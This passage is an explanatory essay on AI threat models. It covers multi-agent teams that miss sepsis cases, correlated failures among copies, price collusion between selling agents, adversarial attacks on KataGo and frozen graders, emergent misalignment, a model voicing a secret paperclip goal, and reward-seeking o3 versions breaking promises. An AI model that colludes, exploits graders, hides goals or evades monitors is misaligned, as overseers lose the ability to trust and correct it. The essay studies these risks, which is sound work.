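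Teams did much worse when their members depended on one another. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running two older models made hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still got most changes accepted, but all the games were bad. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

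### Where a team does worse than one agent

A team can also be less careful than any of its members would be alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

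No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if it treats nobody else. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. They compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. They repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

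With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. However, more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

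Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Another AI model read each run's records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. On average across the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

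Having the agents review one another's work or use a group chat didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's code. The explanation fits the news task less well, and all five models were Claude models. It is also debatable how many extra treatments a hospital should pay for to catch one more case. But the team often made that choice without anyone checking what it meant for patients, which is worse than making it deliberately.

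In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a harder situation, in which each agent works for a different person and all need the same limited resource. They compared teams of agents that could message each other with a single coordinating agent that served everybody. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings, and usually ran each one 20 times per set-up. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents try to get urgent appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full.

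| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value achieved, out of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | Value achieved, out of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

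In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request had nearly always gone out to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to half of cases that agent acted before the message reached its context. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything about the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

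Some of this comes from the set-up, because a coordinator sees every request and a team member starts with only one. But in more than half of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose details had arrived in several calls, the agent handling the case had all the facts and still didn't book the appointment.

Human groups fail in similar ways. People are slower to help in an emergency when others are present, and committees tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic tested whether AI agents do the same as committees by giving groups of four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice and private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

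Other failures look less human. Thirty strangers wouldn't pick the same name for a piece of code. People also can't fix a badly run group by adding a paragraph to everyone's instructions, but added instructions fixed most of the problem at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams then improved from 70.5% to 95.3% and did better than the coordinator.

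So it would be unwise to rely on AI teams being badly organised. In several of these experiments, a few sentences or a designated leader removed much of the problem, and a group of misaligned agents could use the same fixes.

### Defending against a crowd

Someone who pictures the threat as one schemer will look for a hidden long-term goal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this approach misses agents that become misaligned only in certain situations. If many copies meet the same situation, they may all become misaligned at about the same time. Evidence that a model has no consistent secret goal would then offer little reassurance.

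Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents misbehave every day, so staff get used to catching them. If the failures are perfectly correlated, nothing happens on about 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 misbehave. Both cases average ten failures a day, but in the second the company can go months without seeing one and be unprepared when they all happen at once.

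Correlation also weakens monitoring. If an agent makes a certain mistake 1% of the time and an independent monitor misses it 1% of the time, about one mistake gets through in every 10,000 attempts. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it might miss the mistake whenever the agent makes it, and then one gets through in every 100 attempts. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because different companies' models may still share errors if they learned from much of the same text.

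Arresting the leader may be enough to stop a human gang. A group of copies may have no leader, and if it has one, any other copy may be able to take over. But shared weights are also a weakness. Researchers who find a dangerous habit in one copy have learned something about all of them, and a developer that still controls the computers can withdraw the model everywhere at once. The developer loses that option if someone steals or publishes the weights, as in the Agent-4 story, or if so many hospitals and banks depend on the model that it can't be switched off.

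Harm can also occur without a plot. Anthropic ran a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In the second case, an investigator who searched their messages would have found no conspiracy, but customers would still have overpaid. Similarly, none of the agents that worked on the sepsis program needed to want patients to die.

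Testing one agent at a time won't find most of these dangers. Mythos Preview's teams had the largest gap on one of Srinivasan and colleagues' programming tasks and the smallest on the other, so even testing a team on one job may be little help in predicting how it will do on another.

### Finding out whether copies act as one

The most useful experiment would give copies of a model different employers, harmless but conflicting tasks, and a chance to help one another at their employers' expense. If the copies stay loyal to their employers, their shared weights aren't giving them a common goal. If they reliably side with one another, even after researchers vary their instructions and histories, it becomes much more plausible that many copies would act as a single conspirator. Running the same test with models from several companies would show whether rival AIs would restrain one another or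 work together.

Developers could also measure how strongly failures are correlated. They could give a thousand copies with realistic, varied histories the same opportunity to cheat, and record how many take it and how many report it. If the share that cheats stays at a few per cent, that would suggest ordinary monitoring can cope. If it jumps from almost none to almost all after a small change in the situation, safety tests need to search for such changes, because an average from normal use won't reveal them.

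Karnofsky's calculation would be easier to update if AI companies published how many instances they run at once and how much computing power each uses. It would help even more to know how many of those instances can communicate with one another and how long it would take to stop them all.

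## Whether a superhuman system shares human blind spots or has its own

Copies of a model share its mistakes as well as its skills, so knowing which mistakes to expect would help anyone who has to defend against them. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as a human genius expects human mistakes, such as overconfidence, and doesn't expect it to fail at anything a beginner could do. Board games are a good place to test these expectations, because match results show when a program has become better than any person, and anyone can replay the games to see where it went wrong.

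Much of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How the programs learn

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the two parts of a modern Go program to intuition and simulation. The intuition comes from a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The simulation is a tree search, in which the program tries out sequences of promising moves and likely replies, mostly exploring the lines that look best. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

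The network improves through self-play, in which the program plays many games against a copy of itself. Training then brings the network's first suggestions closer to the moves the search favored, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from. Both players are always equally strong, so the program never faces an opponent it has no chance of beating. But they also have the same blind spots, so playing each other can't reveal them.

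### Moves that people had overlooked

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then through self-play. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, it beat Lee, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, its 37th move placed a stone so far from the edge that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play there, but its search rated the move highly, and the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, cites the move as an early sign that such methods could work on scientific problems.

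Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own at move 78. AlphaGo responded badly, and its developers said its estimate of its chances of winning didn't drop until about move 87. So AlphaGo had shown both an unexpected skill and an unexpected weakness in the same match.

Its successor AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, without human games. In chess, it became known for giving up pawns and pieces to restrict its opponent, sometimes for a benefit that took dozens of moves to appear.

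People can learn some of these ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that distinguished the sequence of moves it chose from a worse one. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They treated each as a concept and collected positions in which it pointed to the best move.

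Four grandmasters then tried to solve some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One of their comments on the machine's ideas was "not natural". With only four people, it's hard to separate the effect of the concepts from practice at this kind of puzzle, and Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary. But players this good probably wouldn't have improved so quickly if the ideas were beyond human understanding.

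Other parts of a chess network may be harder to translate into human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may still contain the concepts in a form that this method couldn't detect.

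Go players have had longer to learn from machines. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* describes a 2023 study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. The yearly median on their index of decision quality stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016, and was above 0.7 from 2018.

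The players also became more original. TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* reports that 88% of games in 2018 contained a combination of moves nobody had played before, up from 63% in 2015. According to Scientific American, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, and afterwards they began to appear earlier in the game. Some of the improvement must be imitation, since professionals memorise openings that programs recommend, and a program also graded their moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) argues that players have learned the more general skill of handling complicated positions.

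What worries me less in a game is more serious in a threat model: people understood these moves only afterwards.

Somebody supervising an AI would have to judge an odd-looking step before knowing its outcome, when a brilliant move and a blunder can look much alike.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, came out in 2019. Many professionals have practised with it, but for three years nobody seems to have known a reliable way to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) found one by training an adversarial policy, a strategy that learns to exploit one opponent's errors and needn't be good at Go in general.

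The researchers froze KataGo so that it couldn't learn from its losses. Their new program, the adversary, started with an untrained network and could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its likely moves in any position. When the adversary's tree search reached KataGo's turn, it took a move from that network instead of predicting what a good player would do. The adversary trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

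An adversary that loses every game learns very little, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, they gave KataGo more and more search.

Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Some Go players didn't consider this a real flaw, since people would have scored the same position as a win for KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing fixed the problem, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

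Training against the repaired program exposed a more serious flaw. The second adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates such a ring as almost impossible to capture, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture.

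This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. Beating KataGo doesn't make the adversary a better player overall, because the results run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo.

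Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on an online Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

A player who found these games shocking concluded in a forum post that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether that is true depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo still beats the best professionals in ordinary play, but it isn't superhuman if the word requires beating people who have studied its flaws.

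The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win 1%. Pelrine, playing by hand, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He understood the idea and could adapt it, whereas the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies.

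KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn how they work, and what it learns from other groups doesn't carry over well enough. Self-play alone probably won't correct this, because a copy of KataGo that also evaluates the ring as safe is unlikely to attack it.

### Three attempts at a repair

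A person can explain the trap to a beginner in a few minutes, so a superhuman program should be able to learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

The simplest defence was to train KataGo on positions with a ring. In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from such positions, and he later increased the share. By May 2023, one network won all 50 games against the original adversary using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

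Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had received over twice as much of this practice. One of their adversaries found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times as many as KataGo needs to be superhuman. Wu's best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned when it does.

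For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat the first eight attackers, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate adversary, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

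The third defence replaced the convolutional network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches and might therefore misjudge a large ring, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board more directly. The resulting program, which *Vision transformer* estimates was just short of superhuman, was also vulnerable to rings.

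| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
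| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Repair may still be possible. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Their attackers weren't varied enough for that, since all nine used some kind of ring.

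Later results from other games are also mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, which became harder to exploit as it played more games against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of training agents for a two-player game. Training with varied opponents mostly made the agents more robust, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of these agents.

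*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies, mainly in small card games, an attacker that can forbid its opponent's most useful moves. The attacked agents didn't recover even after further training. Real opponents seldom have that power, so the KataGo experiments are better evidence about ordinary contests.

### What a flaw is worth to defenders

The experiments somewhat support the hope that people could beat a superintelligence without being smarter than it. KataGo was far better than any human at a game with simple rules, and its developer knew which mistake to correct, yet new attacks still succeeded. An AI acting in the outside world faces many more kinds of situations, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve there.

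But finding the ring attack took the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics chip, or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary could also practise throughout against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Defenders facing an unfamiliar AI would have no such copy. The adversary's win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are a better guide to the defenders' chances, though even those programs had learned in much the same way as KataGo.

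Knowing the trick doesn't guarantee success either. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the later ring attacks at 512 visits. He managed to copy the gift attack only when KataGo used practically no search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Repeated attempts like these might not be possible against an AI that noticed the first one.

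So it would be reckless to build a defence around a flaw that nobody has found yet. Defenders would be better placed against an AI that had escaped from its developer, because the developer would still have the original weights. The developer could search its copy for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and try to exploit them in the escaped AI. This would work only while the two copies remained similar enough. An attack that beat the latest KataGo network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an earlier one.

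People may have equally silly blind spots, but nobody can look for them by playing a grandmaster millions of times without the grandmaster learning from the games. A digital mind is easy to copy, which also makes its weaknesses easier to find.

An AI that supervises another AI is much more exposed. Companies use AI models to grade other models' work during training. If the grader stays the same while another model tries millions of times to get a high score, the grader is in the same position as the frozen KataGo. The model in training needn't intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning also rewards work that exploits the grader's mistakes. Gleave and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to satisfy a flawed overseer instead of doing its task.

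Adding an overseer from another company may not solve the problem. Ring attacks work against Go programs from several organisations and against two kinds of network, so the weakness probably comes from a training method they share. A human overseer would help with rings, which even weak players can judge correctly, but might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

Training the overseer against attackers seems more promising. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that learned to attack several other models while they learned to resist it. The defenders improved faster and became more robust than those that faced an unchanging attacker. But the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, much as Tseng and colleagues' attackers kept returning to rings, so the defenders may still be vulnerable to others it never tried.

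### Arrogance, boredom and boasting

In films, the villain underestimates the hero, loses patience, or explains the plan before carrying it out. A planner who pictures a superintelligence as a human genius may hope it will make similar mistakes.

Two of KataGo's behaviors can look like arrogance but have other explanations. KataGo estimates that it is almost certain to win just before it loses a ring of stones, because its network misjudges those particular positions. Its estimates are much better in normal games. When Pelrine copied the gift attack, he found it easy to take two sides of the board because KataGo was ahead and didn't defend them hard, but a system trained mainly to win has little reason to play for extra points.

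Without search, the frozen KataGo network lost all 1,048 games to the ring adversary. An arrogant person might become more careful after an embarrassing defeat, but these losses did not change how KataGo played. A fixed weakness helps a defender more than arrogance would, because the same attack keeps working, but only until somebody updates the network.

Boredom is an even less promising weakness, because a network with fixed weights doesn't tire. Boasting also gains it nothing, since self-play rewards only winning.

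Language models are a harder case, because they learned from text by people who get bored, boast and overestimate themselves. The models in Epoch AI's research test, for example, overstated their results. But a model may pick up one human habit without the others that usually come with it, and further training or different instructions may remove that habit. A chatbot that writes boastfully could still keep a secret, and none of the OpenAI agents that organised without permission is known to have alerted the company.

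Susceptibility to misdirection may be a more reliable weakness than vanity, because no mind can examine every possibility. Pelrine's ring attack, which took him many attempts, succeeded after he made his last threat look like an ordinary attempt to capture valuable stones. KataGo had a final chance to save the ring but played elsewhere. Conjurers distract audiences in a similar way, and the researchers remark that "an inhuman weakness may have a surprisingly human component". Even so, a mind that can examine more possibilities is harder to distract, and more search did make KataGo harder to beat.

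### Measuring how long the flaws last

Researchers could attack each new version of KataGo at the same number of visits and record how much computing power it takes to find a trick that wins half the games. If finding one comes to take more computing power than training KataGo, flaws like the ring will hardly matter in practice. If it still takes only a few per cent of the training compute as KataGo gets stronger, greater skill isn't removing these flaws.

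Defenders would learn more from a contest in which the teams had no copy of the program. An organiser could keep a new Go program on a private server and allow each team only 20 games against it, using any computers they liked. If teams weaker than the program at ordinary Go won regularly, it would be more reasonable to rely on finding a flaw in an emergency.

To test AI oversight, a company could freeze an AI grader, train other models against it for different lengths of time, and have people grade a random sample of the models' work. If the AI's grades kept rising after the human grades had started to fall, the models would be learning to exploit the grader. Repeating the test with graders from several companies would show whether the same exploits work on all of them.

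Human-like flaws are easier to test for. Researchers could give an agent a thousand dull inspections in a row, or ask it to keep an achievement secret from someone who seems eager to admire it. They would have to repeat the tests with different instructions and after further training, since a hostile system might not have the same habits as the one they tested.

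## Whether an advanced AI would be cold and logical

Film robots tend to have no temper, unlike film villains, who gloat and lose patience. The robots reason perfectly, don't understand feelings and take orders literally. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, calculates faster than anyone else on the ship and spends years trying to understand jokes. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew without raising its voice, though it fits the type less well than people remember, because it says it is afraid as the last astronaut disconnects it. Mr Spock isn't a machine, but he has the same manner. In a 1966 *Star Trek* episode cited by *If Anyone Builds It*, he loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and complains that Kirk's inspired play is illogical.

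Someone who imagines a dangerous AI as this kind of robot will expect it to be brilliant at planning but bad at persuasion. They will also expect it to sound cold and to cause disasters by misunderstanding what people want.

### Language models reversed the stereotype

The first widely used chatbots had almost the opposite strengths to those of a cold, logical machine. They could write a tactful letter to a grieving friend, but got sums wrong that a pocket calculator gets right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists some well-known errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". In another of the paper's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user the sum was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct.

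Both the tact and the errors make sense for a system that learned from human text. To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters know and want. Marks and colleagues show part of a story written by a model trained only to predict text. In it, Linda wants a reference from a former colleague, David, who secretly wants the same job, so he writes her a lukewarm one. The story makes sense only if the writer keeps Linda's knowledge separate from David's.

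Arithmetic leaves less room for error than writing does. A condolence letter that sounds like other good ones is usually good, but a sum with one wrong digit is wrong even though it looks like a correct one. Spelling is difficult for a different reason, since models process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) used five standard tests to measure what six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, know about feelings. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took part in studies comparing them with the originals. The new versions weren't equivalent in some respects, such as how clear and realistic the questions seemed, but the differences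 were all below a quarter of a standard deviation.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude only that models can give answers consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions. Some of the test questions may have appeared in the models' training text. Still, the fictional robot baffled by feelings would have done badly on these tests however much it had read. Knowledge of emotions is as useful to a swindler as to a therapist, and the tests did not measure whether the models care how anyone feels.

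A chatbot can also be too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company said it had given too much weight to immediate reactions, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Many people were attached to GPT-4o, though. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, some users protested as if they had lost a friend, and the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers.

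By late 2026, the best models could prove hard theorems as well as write letters, so the idea that AI is good with words but bad at math was out of date.

### Kasparov's mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "mechanomorphism" for the assumption that a machine must think in the rigid, literal way people expect of machines. Their main example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. When an interviewer asked him in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world champion, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because he thought chess required intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing poetry or conducting the interview.

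Seven years later Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue. In the first game it gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that no computer would do this, because the benefit was too far ahead to calculate. He lost that game but won the match, partly by giving the computer no definite goal. He concluded that he probably had a few years left before a computer could beat him in a match, but Deep Blue did so the next year.

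Kasparov was right that Deep Blue lacked intuition. It judged each position by fairly simple rules, but it examined so many positions that the long-term effects of a broken pawn structure influenced its moves. It also played well without any passion for chess, although a young human player who lost all interest in the game would soon play badly. Kasparov had in effect imagined a human player without the creativity, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe his mistake as anthropomorphism with an extra step.

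Yudkowsky and Soares find the same kind of mistake in stories where an AI carries out an order until it wipes out humanity, without realising that nobody wanted this. They argue that an AI good enough at prediction to do so much damage would know what its operators had meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. Language models have made it easier to believe that such an AI would know, since they are already good at guessing what a badly worded request means.

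### The case for human psychology

Yudkowsky and Soares reject comparisons with people as firmly as comparisons with lawnmowers. By contrast, Marks and colleagues, who wrote their article for Anthropic, think that human psychology is often a good guide to today's chatbots. In their view, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and this is mostly who users deal with. The network that does the simulating may be nothing like a person, but we can still sensibly ask what the Assistant wants, just as we can ask what Hamlet wants.

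The strongest evidence for this view is probably emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards it also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, which has no obvious connection with code. Both behaviors reflect a similar character, though. Someone who quietly puts security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious or at least careless, so the training made the model more like that sort of person.

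This explanation also predicts how to prevent the effect. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, a model that provides it is only following instructions, and models trained this way don't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. In a stranger example that involved no malice, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also started to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

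Researchers also found some evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the training had strengthened a villainous persona the model had already learned.

The text used to train language models includes stories about villainous AIs. In one test of Claude Opus 4, researchers started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but paperclips are the standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Fictional AIs such as HAL could therefore be a slightly better guide to real AI behavior than they would otherwise be, because a model trained to play an AI may draw on stories about how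 AIs behave. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse.

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They worry that an assistant might sabotage its developer in revenge for being made to do work it never agreed to. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a similar scenario as anthropomorphic, but a system that imitates people might show resentment even if intelligence doesn't require it.

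### What the friendly character leaves out

The obvious objection is that the character is a performance. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, so people can talk about what the role "believes" without assuming there is a person behind it. Developers also shape the role deliberately. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, argues that most other companies never worked out a coherent character and ended up with one that talks in "customer service voice all the time".

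Whether the performance is sincere may not matter much for a threat model. As Shanahan and colleagues pointed out, an AI that plays a character fighting for survival can do as much harm as one that really wants to survive. Sincerity matters more when somebody treats a warm manner as evidence of good intentions.

Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the Assistant is the only thing in the system with aims. At one extreme, an alien mind with its own aims could be playing the Assistant and could stop. At the other, the network has no aims of its own and only runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program.

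One of their experiments is hard to fit into the simplest version of the second view. They wrote a user message describing a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, a probability problem about dice, and one it dislikes, a plan to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model gave an 88% chance to the side that led to the dice problem and a 1% chance to the other. Across many variants, the model before its later training usually gave each side about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences had influenced the text of the user's message.

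Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as part of a computer file. That looks much more like text prediction than like an alien mind that the chat persona had been hiding.

Reinforcement learning could also add motives that have little to do with the Assistant's character. One candidate is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026) distinguishes from reward-hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model reward-hacks when it scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend. A program in a boat-racing game did this by going in circles, although it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning, so it can behave properly just because a grader might catch it cheating.

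If a grader rewards helpfulness, a model's good behaviour doesn't show whether it wants to be helpful or wants a good grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

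They applied this test to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. After more reinforcement learning, the gap between the two conditions had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points, although nobody had asked the model to care about the grader.

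The design rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, the model might have assumed that users shared them. If the researchers had stated the preferences in the task itself, the model might have recognised a test. But invented documents can have side effects, and both sets made the early version more honest than it had been. The experiment also doesn't show how a finished o3 would behave after safety training.

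vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models care about the grader.

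Variety in training might be one reason for the difference. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which a shortcut for one task helps only with similar tasks, while working out what a grader wants can help with nearly all of them. In this model, more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely to prevail over shortcuts. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that an AI gets no better at pleasing graders by getting better at the tasks themselves.

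A trait can also spread during training without helping the model earn reward. If a model's curt answers happen to be its more careful ones, training that rewards careful answers will make the model curter, even though nobody rewarded curtness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system, where a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative. So an AI could become colder or warmer by accident, and the change would be very weak evidence about its aims.

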